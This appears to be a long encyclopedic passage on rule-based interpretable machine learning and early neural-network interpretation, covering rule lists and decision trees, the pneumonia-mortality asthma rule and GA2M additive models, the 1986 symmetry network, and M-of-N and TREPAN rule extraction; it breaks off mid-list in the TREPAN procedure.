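# Rule-based interpretable machine learning and the later effort to reverse-engineer neural networks

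## Three ways to make a learned model transparent

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to make learned models understandable to people. A programmer writes the rules that an ordinary program follows, but in machine learning a person supplies examples and a fitting procedure, which determines the details of the model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people decide how such models learn but not what they learn. Since the 1980s researchers have tried three approaches to making these models understandable. Many restricted their models to forms that a person can read, such as a short series of if-then rules. Others kept models that nobody could read and described their behaviour from outside. More recently, and in large numbers since about 2020, researchers have tried to reconstruct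 the computations inside neural networks.

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which every example pairs an input with the correct output. In a hospital, the input might be a patient's age, blood pressure and diagnoses, and the output whether the patient had a stroke within a year. Each named quantity in the input is called an input variable. Training searches for a model whose outputs are close to the correct ones. But accuracy on the training examples does not show that a model will work on new ones. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) gives the example of a rule that looks up a patient's name, which classifies every patient in the training data correctly but is useless for anyone else. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on examples held back from training.

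### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules that ends in a default. The "if" part of a rule, called its antecedent, contains one or more conditions on the input. The first rule whose antecedent is true gives the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, learned a four-line list from records of the people aboard the Titanic. The records give each person's sex, travel class or crew membership, and status as an adult or child.

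| Order | Antecedent | Chance of survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and adult | 21% | 19–23% |
| 2 | Otherwise, 3rd class | 44% | 38–51% |
| 3 | Otherwise, 1st class | 96% | 92–99% |
| 4 | Everyone else (default) | 88% | 82–94% |

A man travelling first class matches the first antecedent, so his predicted chance of survival is 21%, and the 96% on the third line does not apply to him. A girl in second class is not an adult male and is in neither third nor first class, so she gets the default prediction of 88%. The order of the lines matters. The third line mentions only first class, but its 96% describes women and children in first class, because the first line already covers the men.

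A decision tree starts from a single test, its root. Each outcome of a test leads along a branch either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. The Titanic list becomes a tree if its root tests for adult males: "yes" leads to a leaf marked 21%, and "no" leads to the test for third class. The tree grows only on the "no" side, so a rule list is a one-sided tree. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a tree can also be converted into rules by writing each path from root to leaf as a rule, with the tests along the path as its antecedent.

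A decision list has a simpler shape than a decision tree, but each of its rules may combine several conditions, while a tree usually tests one variable at a time. Rivest (1987) proved in *Learning Decision Lists* that lists with at most k conditions per rule can express every function that a tree of depth k can, and some that no tree of that depth can.

### From hand-written rules to learned ones

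The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s already used if-then rules, which programmers obtained by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used them to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) lists understandability among the program's design goals. When MYCIN asked a question, a physician could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. Repeating the command traced the reasoning up to the program's overall goal, and a HOW command traced the other branches of the reasoning downward.

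Writing the rules was slow. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) put the usual rate at a few rules per day, when a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Learning rules from examples offered a way around this bottleneck, and several programs that did this appeared within about ten years. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues published the tree learner CART in 1984. Quinlan's ID3 led to C4.5, which became a standard point of comparison. Rivest introduced decision lists in 1987 and described them as a general pattern preceded by its exceptions.

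Most of these programs were greedy: they built a model one piece at a time, took the piece with the best score at that moment and never reconsidered it. Quinlan illustrates the procedure with 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some activity and 5 not. ID3 measures the uncertainty of such a group in bits:

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940

A group with only one class scores 0, and an even split scores 1. Dividing the mornings by weather outlook gives four overcast mornings (all suitable), five sunny ones (two suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The average uncertainty falls to 0.694, a gain of 0.246 bits. Humidity would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so outlook becomes the root. ID3 then repeats the calculation inside each group. Bau (2024) explains in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* that CART works much the same way but uses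 a different score.

The test that works best on its own may not belong in the best tree. Two input variables may be informative only in combination, and a greedy program then has no reason to choose either. Letham and colleagues demonstrated the problem with noughts and crosses. Their data contained every possible final board, and since "X" can win in exactly eight ways, a list of eight rules classifies all of them. Their own method found such a list in each of five trials. CART averaged 90% accuracy and C5.0, a successor to C4.5, averaged 94%, although perfect trees exist. On another standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues compare a greedy CART tree of 16 leaves with an optimised tree of 9. The smaller tree was right on 73% of the held-back examples and the CART tree on 69%.

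Programmers accepted greedy methods because finding the best tree was too slow. That problem is NP-complete, one of a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Rivest's algorithm builds a rule list greedily. It looks for any antecedent that picks out remaining examples of a single class, adds that rule to the list, deletes those examples and repeats. If some list with antecedents of the permitted size fits the data perfectly, the algorithm quickly finds one. Finding the shortest such list is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems. Length matters a good deal to a reader, and much of the later work on rule lists is about finding short ones without greedy methods.

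To see how much complexity the data required, Holte compared C4.5 with rules that used a single input variable on 16 datasets. The one-variable rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, and only 3.1 points less accurate on 14 of the 16. They failed badly on the other two, including a chess dataset where they scored 67.6% against 99.2% for C4.5, so a simple rule is not always enough. To make rule learning faster, Cohen (1995) presented RIPPER in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*. According to lecture slides on *RIPPER*, it grows one rule at a time on two thirds of the data and immediately prunes it on the remainder. It matched or beat the rule-making version of C4.5 on 22 of 37 problems and could handle hundreds of thousands of examples.

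### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. The first layer receives the input variables, and the last produces the prediction. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program measures the error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times.

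Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. Räz (2024) notes in *ML interpretability* that each weight in a linear model gives the strength with which one input variable counts towards the output. A weight deep inside a network has no such direct meaning, because its contribution depends on thousands or billions of other weights. Researchers instead look for internal features, which are patterns that one neuron or a direction across many neurons represents, such as an edge in an image. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both these patterns and input variables, although the two are different.

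Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the calculation. From each token's numbers, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores one token's query against the keys of other tokens, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Some heads link verbs with their objects, such as "baked" with "cake". Each layer contains many heads working in parallel, as well as ordinary neurons. A typical language model ends by giving a probability for every possible next token.

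### What each kind of explanation is about

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one constrained, in ways that suit its field of use, to make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. An opaque model, or black box, is either too complicated for a person to follow or a trade secret. The Titanic list is its own explanation. The rules that gave the man in first class 21% also show why he received it, so the explanation cannot differ from the calculation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes the same point about small trees, that someone who understands the whole tree has an explanation of every prediction. Size matters because a list of a thousand rules is readable only in principle. Other readable models include additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input variable.

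Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less capable. Kadem and Zheng hold that they usually are, with exceptions, while Rudin and colleagues deny that any general trade-off exists. Their case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where most methods perform about equally well, and Holte's results are consistent with it. For images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word carries little meaning, they grant that neural networks have the advantage, but argue that designers can build interpretable networks without losing accuracy.

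A post hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place and adds a second object, often a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the opaque one. For a neural network that predicts survival on the Titanic, the surrogate could be a decision tree trained to reproduce the network's predictions rather than the passengers' actual fates. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates, which imitate the model on all the training data, from local ones, which imitate it only around one input. Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models give the same output. If the tree and the network agree on 950 passengers out of 1,000, fidelity is 95%.

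A surrogate can have high fidelity without being accurate or faithful. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Suppose the Titanic network relies on ticket prices and the surrogate on class of travel. The two could agree almost everywhere because first-class tickets cost most, but the surrogate would explain the predictions with a variable that the network never used.

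The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) uses "faithfulness" for agreement between predictions, while *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness (the same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (the same internal steps).

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those internal steps. It typically identifies circuits, parts of a network that researchers believe each carry out one identifiable computation. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about part of the model, rather than the whole model or a replacement for it, and it can be wrong. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the standard procedure as decomposing the network, describing the pieces and validating the description. Bau traces the field's ambition to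 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights of a small network that distinguished symmetric from asymmetric rows of pixels and found an algorithm they could understand.

Validation usually means intervening on the network by changing or removing an internal part to see how the output changes. Kadem and Zheng describe how researchers came to insist on this. Early studies treated the share of attention each head gives to each word as an explanation of a model's decisions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different shares could yield the same predictions. The same year, Michel and colleagues set the output of individual heads to zero in BERT, a transformer with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little. But setting a head to zero can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average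 output. Removing one head can also be misleading if another does the same job, because the output barely changes even though removing both may severely hurt performance.

Researchers disagree about whether this third approach is separate from the second. Kadem and Zheng treat them as separate, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classes mechanistic tools as post hoc, because researchers apply them to finished models and many of the tools only approximate the model's computation. Both classifications are reasonable, since Kadem and Zheng's is based on what researchers are trying to explain and the other is based on when they do it.

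### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a pneumonia study from the 1990s and a language model from 2026, though the two share few technical details.

Räz distinguishes three things an explanation of a model can be about: the function the model computes (which outputs go with which inputs), the inner workings that compute it, and what the model may reveal about the world. The Titanic list gives the whole function, but it does not establish that a third-class ticket caused anyone's death.

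Transparency also depends on vocabulary. MYCIN's first explanation command displayed rules in LISP, a programming language, and mainly helped its programmers find faults. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, the team added an English translation so that physicians could use it. Rules about age or sex already use familiar terms, but internal features have no names until a researcher supplies them, and the researcher may choose badly.

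Each kind of explanation has its own test. Researchers test a rule list's predictions on held-back examples, a surrogate by measuring its agreement with its model (fidelity), and a circuit through interventions. An explanation can seem sensible without passing any of these tests. Kadem and Zheng call that quality plausibility and stress that it is independent of faithfulness. Designers' assurances are not enough either. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that several supposedly interpretable designs later failed to give faithful explanations. Testing whether a person can use an explanation requires separate experiments with people.

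Finally, an explanation can be incomplete. MYCIN could display every rule behind its advice, but the rules did not include the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises. Its builders found this most serious when teaching students, who could not be expected to know those reasons already.

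## Pneumonia risk: a learned rule that cast doubt on a neural network

In the mid-1990s a group of physicians and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Reliable predictions could help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home, where care was far cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted input variables. The group decided against using the network on patients, largely because of a rule about asthma.

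### The data and the rule learner

The records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 input variables, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One program generated many plausible rules. For example, a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 was at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 was at high risk. A second program ranked the rules by strength and kept those above a cutoff, chosen to minimize the cost of errors on the training data. If the rules that applied to a patient disagreed, the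 program added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger total. This weighted vote differs from a rule list, in which the first matching rule decides.

Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so it mattered how heavily each error was weighted. When both errors were weighted equally, the rules put 98.9% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 422 of those patients died. When wrongly sending a patient home was weighted 30 times as heavily, the low-risk group shrank to 1,521 patients, of whom 15 died. That 1% death rate was what the project's clinicians wanted, although the share of correct predictions fell from 90% to 45%.

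The asthma rule appears in a later account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), but in neither of the earlier papers. Caruana had worked on the neural network as a graduate student. According to the 2015 account, the program learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that fewer of them died.

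The doctors' explanation is plausible, but these accounts do not describe anyone checking it against treatment records. Retellings have made it sound more certain than it was. For example, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* attributes the pattern to "hospital policy", as if the data came from one hospital.

The rule was dangerous because every patient in the 14,199 records had been in hospital. To use the records for admission decisions, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the doctors were right, asthma violated that assumption, because asthmatics survived as a result of hospital care. A model that rated them low-risk could recommend withholding that care. Testing the model on held-back patients would not expose the mistake, since the asthmatics among them had received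 the same care. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced better data, but the researchers considered this unethical.

### Why the team rejected the network

A common measure of a risk model is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural network scored 0.86 on one of the project's datasets and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the other dataset, which covered 14,199 inpatients, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher. The team still chose logistic regression.

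Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. The asthma problem could be fixed in the network too, for example by retraining it without asthmatics. The team worried more about patterns in the network that they had not discovered. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example: if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

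The team probably gave up less accuracy than the larger gap suggests. The 0.86 and 0.77 match figures in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. That study used 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home, and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training patients but 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of them, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables was the cause. A model of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863. On the 14,199 inpatients, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other over the range that the 1997 study examined.

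Simple scoring rules became part of pneumonia research. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used data on 14,199 inpatients to sort patients into five classes. The 2005 study also cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

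### Had the network learned the same pattern?

Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In 2017 Caruana put it more cautiously, saying he was "pretty sure". The inference is reasonable, because the network received asthma as an input and trained on the same kind of records, and logistic regression, a very different method, had also found the pattern. But nobody had looked inside the network. It could have given asthma almost no weight, or combined it with other variables in a way that lowered the predicted risk for some patients and raised it for others.

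The team could have checked whether the network had learned that asthma lowers risk by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. This requires no understanding of the weights, and the team could have repeated it for every input variable. The published accounts do not mention such a test. Changing one variable at a time would have missed patterns that appear only in particular combinations of variables, and there are 1,035 possible pairs alone.

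The network was not very large, with eight hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and about 600 weights. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 475 conditions in total, so few doctors would have read a whole set. But each rule used medical terms and could be understood without the others, while a single weight in the network meant little by itself. Researchers were already working on ways to extract rules from trained networks, but the team relied on the rules it had learned directly from the data.

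In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues later trained new networks on the 14,199 patients and fitted surrogate models to show how the networks' predictions varied with each input variable. In one check, they gave a network only coarse ranges for blood oxygen and breathing rate, and the surrogate recovered the boundaries of those ranges from the network's outputs. The method could be used to look for an asthma effect in the new networks, but the results could not establish what the old network had learned.

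### An additive model with pairwise terms

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that was meant to be both accurate and readable. It extends the generalized additive model (GAM), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the late 1980s. A GAM replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve, so that risk can stay flat up to the age of 50, say, and then climb. The extended version, called GA2M, adds terms for pairs of variables:

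g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, and g converts it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two variables, which a reader can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no two-variable terms.

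The fitting program builds the curves from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the remaining error. It then ranks all 1,035 pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain. For pneumonia it kept 10 pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms, including the 46 single variables. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data and averaged the results, which also gave them rough error bars for every curve.

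The model makes a prediction by adding the score from each graph to the baseline. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. Each added point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, so if everything else stays the same, it raises the risk from 10% to at least about 23%.

Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The data covered almost 300,000 patients, with 3,956 input variables for each. They compared the method's AUCs with those of random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

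| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM (single variables only) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The table does not include a neural network, although Caruana says that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. The better of Tan and colleagues' two new networks scored 0.822, lower than even logistic regression in the table, but the two studies may have divided the patients differently. The differences between the pneumonia scores are small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the safest reading is that the additive model lost no accuracy on these data.

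### Reading and editing the asthma term

The asthma term has one score for patients with asthma and another for those without. The score for asthma is negative, so the GA2M had learned the old pattern again. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged.

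Deleting the asthma term makes the model ignore asthma, which is still wrong if asthmatics are at higher risk without hospital care. Redrawing the term is closer to what doctors believe, but someone has to choose the new score, and it cannot be determined from records of treated asthmatics. Testing on held-out patients does not help, because the same treatment affected their death rates. A repair that makes the model safer for admission decisions might therefore lower its AUC.

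Caruana (2017) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that when a variable also appears in pairwise terms, part of its effect can move from its own curve into those terms without changing any prediction. Anyone who edits the curve therefore needs to check the pairwise terms too. He also recommends keeping a troublesome variable in the training data and editing its effect afterwards. If the variable is left out, related variables such as wheezing may absorb some of its effect, making it harder to find.

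The graphs also showed patterns the old rule learner had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later said the same of heart disease. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed to edit the terms if further investigation confirmed it.

### What the graphs could not settle

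The same model predicts a higher risk of death for patients with cancer and a lower risk for patients with asthma. It learned both patterns from the same records by the same procedure, and its graphs don't show which one is misleading. Readers accept the cancer pattern and question the asthma pattern because of what they already know about medicine. They would probably have missed a misleading pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

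Risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance explained the first jump and different treatment of very old patients the second, but they could not rule out an artefact of the model. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the database recorded normal readings as zero, which left no values in that range. The 1997 study had mentioned this coding in a note to its list of variables, but the graph made its effect visible.

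Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal effects. The model describes associations, and adding or removing a variable can change the curves for the others. Whether a pattern needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the asthma term unchanged, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would want to change it.

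The larger a model is, the less of it people can check. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays. Such a list is a useful summary of a prediction, but it would leave out a term that wrongly lowers predicted risk, as asthma did.

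In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data learns some patterns that are wrong for its intended use. He wants clinicians involved from the start of a project and expects them to correct the model before release. He added that many of the people who later use it only want a red, yellow or green signal.

### Later evidence on additive models and expert edits

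Recent work supports the idea that a readable model can be simplified or corrected without losing much accuracy. *ParamBoost* (2026), which fits smooth curves and lets the user constrain them, reports that a much simpler version often performed as well as or better than a complex one. *Beyond the ATE* (2025) describes a related readable model for the effects of a treatment over time. One of its curves implied an effect at the moment of treatment, before any could have occurred. Correcting that curve by hand and adding other constraints from domain knowledge did not significantly worsen performance.

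In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), engineers apply the same idea to additive models of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. They look for stretches of a curve that contradict physical knowledge and replace the curve with one fitted to the part they trust. They then rebuild the pairwise terms from the corrected curves and replace the regions that deviate most from what they expect.

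However, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that an edit was right. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) found that prostate cancer models performed about equally well with and without constraints based on clinical knowledge, except when there were very few training cases. These were boosted trees rather than additive models, but the researchers asked whether arbitrary constraints would be just as harmless, which is a question for both kinds of model. If so, a good score after an edit would not show that the expert's knowledge was correct.

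An experiment can provide better evidence where one is possible. *SeqMaestro* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines, a descendant of the GA2M method, to study how the properties of RNA and DNA sequences affect biological measurements. It recommends checking how many sequences support each bend in a curve. If a curve suggests a threshold, biologists can make new sequences on either side of it and measure them. Doctors could not ethically test a curve by sending asthmatics with pneumonia home.

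## Early attempts to read rules out of neural networks

While the pneumonia team learned its rules from patient records, other researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. Some worked from the weights, an approach used on a tiny network in a famous 1986 paper. Others studied only the outputs.

### The symmetry network of 1986

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described backpropagation, now the standard way of training neural networks. They wanted to show that hidden units could learn to represent useful properties of a task without anyone specifying those properties.

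One of their networks took a row of six zeros and ones and decided whether it was symmetric about its midpoint. A single digit is no evidence either way, so the task needs hidden units, and this network had two. Its weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and training went through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. The first hidden unit ended up with these weights:

| Position in the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
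|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |

Weights at mirrored positions are equal and opposite, so for the symmetric row 110011 the unit receives 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0. The second hidden unit has practically the same weights with the signs reversed, so it also receives 0. Both units have a negative bias, a constant added to their input, which keeps them off when their weighted inputs sum to zero. The output unit has a positive bias and stays on unless a hidden unit suppresses it, so it is on for 110011, which means "symmetric".

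The row 100100 is not symmetric. It sends 14.2 − 7.2 = 7.0 to the first hidden unit, which switches on and suppresses the output. The reversed row, 001001, sends −7.0 to the first unit and about +7 to the second, so the second suppresses the output instead.

The weights' sizes matter as well as their signs. If all six had a magnitude of 7.2, the row 100100 would produce 7.2 − 7.2 = 0 and the network would wrongly classify it as symmetric. The learned magnitudes are in a ratio of about 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible left halves a different total, so only the mirror image of a left half can cancel its total exactly. The totals run from −3.6 for 010 to 21.4 for 101, in steps of about 3.6.

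This explanation covers every possible input, and anyone can check it by hand. Few later explanations of neural networks come close to being as complete or as easy to check. However, this explanation does not show why training found this solution rather than another.

The network in the paper's second example was harder to interpret. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a five-layer network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and was trained to name the relative or relatives. It learned 100 of the 104 facts in training and then answered the other four correctly. To make the weights easier to understand, the researchers shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large. One hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the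 Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information explicitly, because each person had a separate input unit.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the 1986 paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. They argue that the researchers inspected the weights and activations and checked whether the learned algorithm matched human intuition about the task. This fits the symmetry analysis, which derives an algorithm from a trained network's weights. It fits the family-tree analysis less well, because the published version names the roles of three hidden units but does not work out how the later layers combine them to find Colin's aunts.

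The researchers also examined the weights for a different purpose, which was to demonstrate a training method, and their whole symmetry analysis fits in a figure caption. Bau describes them as looking for a plausible model of the brain, although they acknowledged in the paper that backpropagation in its existing form was not one. They also did not intervene on either network. Intervening on the symmetry network would have added little, because arithmetic already predicts the effect of changing any weight. But in the family-tree network, changing the "generation" unit could have tested whether the network really used it to represent generation.

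It is harder to judge which work came first. Barez and colleagues begin their history with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 studied what certain kinds of network could represent, not what a particular network had learned. They also cite a separate 1986 paper by Hinton that found interpretable neurons. The claim by Mueller and colleagues is reasonable if it refers to recovering a complete algorithm from learned weights, but doubtful if it means that nobody had interpreted hidden units before.

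### From weights to "M of N" rules

By 1995 there were enough methods for extracting rules that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a classification. According to the summary in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), *decompositional* methods generate rules from a network's parameters, *pedagogical* methods generate them from its behaviour, and *eclectic* methods combine the two.

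A doctoral thesis by Craven (1996), *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the decompositional approach with a single unit. It has five yes/no inputs with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the others are. That gives a rule that always holds. There are three such rules from which no condition can be dropped:

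- inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on
- inputs 1 and 2 are on, and input 5 is off
- inputs 1 and 3 are on, and input 5 is off

In a larger network, a program can repeat this for every hidden and output unit and chain the rules together. The search is large because each input can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether an input can only raise or only lower the unit's activation, which reduces the number to 2ⁿ, still more than a million with 20 inputs.

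Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that such searches also produced too many rules to read, and warned that researchers might drown in "a sea of rules". In 1988, Saito and Nakano had extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs, even though they limited each rule to four conditions.

Towell and Shavlik's own method looks for a more compact pattern. Together, the three rules in Craven's example require input 1 and at least two of three further conditions: input 2 on, input 3 on, input 5 off. Towell and Shavlik called this kind of test an "M of N" rule because it is satisfied when at least M of its N conditions are true.

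Their program first groups each unit's incoming links by weight and sets every weight in a group to the group's average. It deletes groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or never did on the training examples. It then retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed, because earlier steps may have shifted the point at which each unit switches on. Finally, it writes one rule for each unit and simplifies it where possible.

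In one worked example, a unit has four links with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large links alone add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between those totals, so the small links never affect whether the unit activates. The program deletes them, which leaves a "2 of 3" rule: the unit activates when at least two of the three inputs with large weights are active.

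The method relied on an unusual kind of network, which Towell and Shavlik built from textbook rules instead of starting with random weights. They gave the network a unit for each intermediate conclusion in the rules and then trained it on examples. They assumed that every unit would be almost fully on or fully off, and that training would not change what the units meant. The extracted rules could then use the textbook's names for the hidden units, whereas the hidden units in an ordinary network have no names to use.

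They tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 DNA letters long. The original rules, taken from the biological literature, recognised none of the promoters because they required perfect matches at too many positions. After training, the network had about 3,000 links. The M-of-N program reduced it to nine rules, which allowed some mismatches. An older method that searched for ordinary rules produced an average of 322 rules, with 1,582 conditions.

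The M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network on new sequences, and they agreed with it on 99% of the training examples. When the network was wrong, however, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time. On a second DNA problem, the agreement was 93% overall and 31% when the network was wrong. The rules therefore reproduced the network's correct answers much better than its mistakes. This may be an advantage for a biologist interested in DNA, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out why a network fails.

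The original rules included a condition about the twist of the DNA molecule, but after training the network no longer used it. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that DNA outside the two main binding sites matters less than the twist hypothesis implies. Other programs that revised the same rules directly also dropped the condition or rarely used it, so the extraction method was probably not responsible.

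### TREPAN: fitting a tree to a network's outputs

TREPAN, the program Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network without using the network's weights. It treats the network as an oracle, submitting any inputs it chooses and building the tree from the network's answers.

The procedure has seven steps:

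1. Run the network on every training example and record its output in place of the true answer.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most.
4. Gather at least 1,000 cases for that leaf. If too few training examples reach it, generate artificial ones that satisfy all the tests above it, and run the network on those.
5. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test.
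6. Add a new leaf for each outcome. Leave a leaf as it is if the program is 95% confident that at least 95% of its cases belong to one class.
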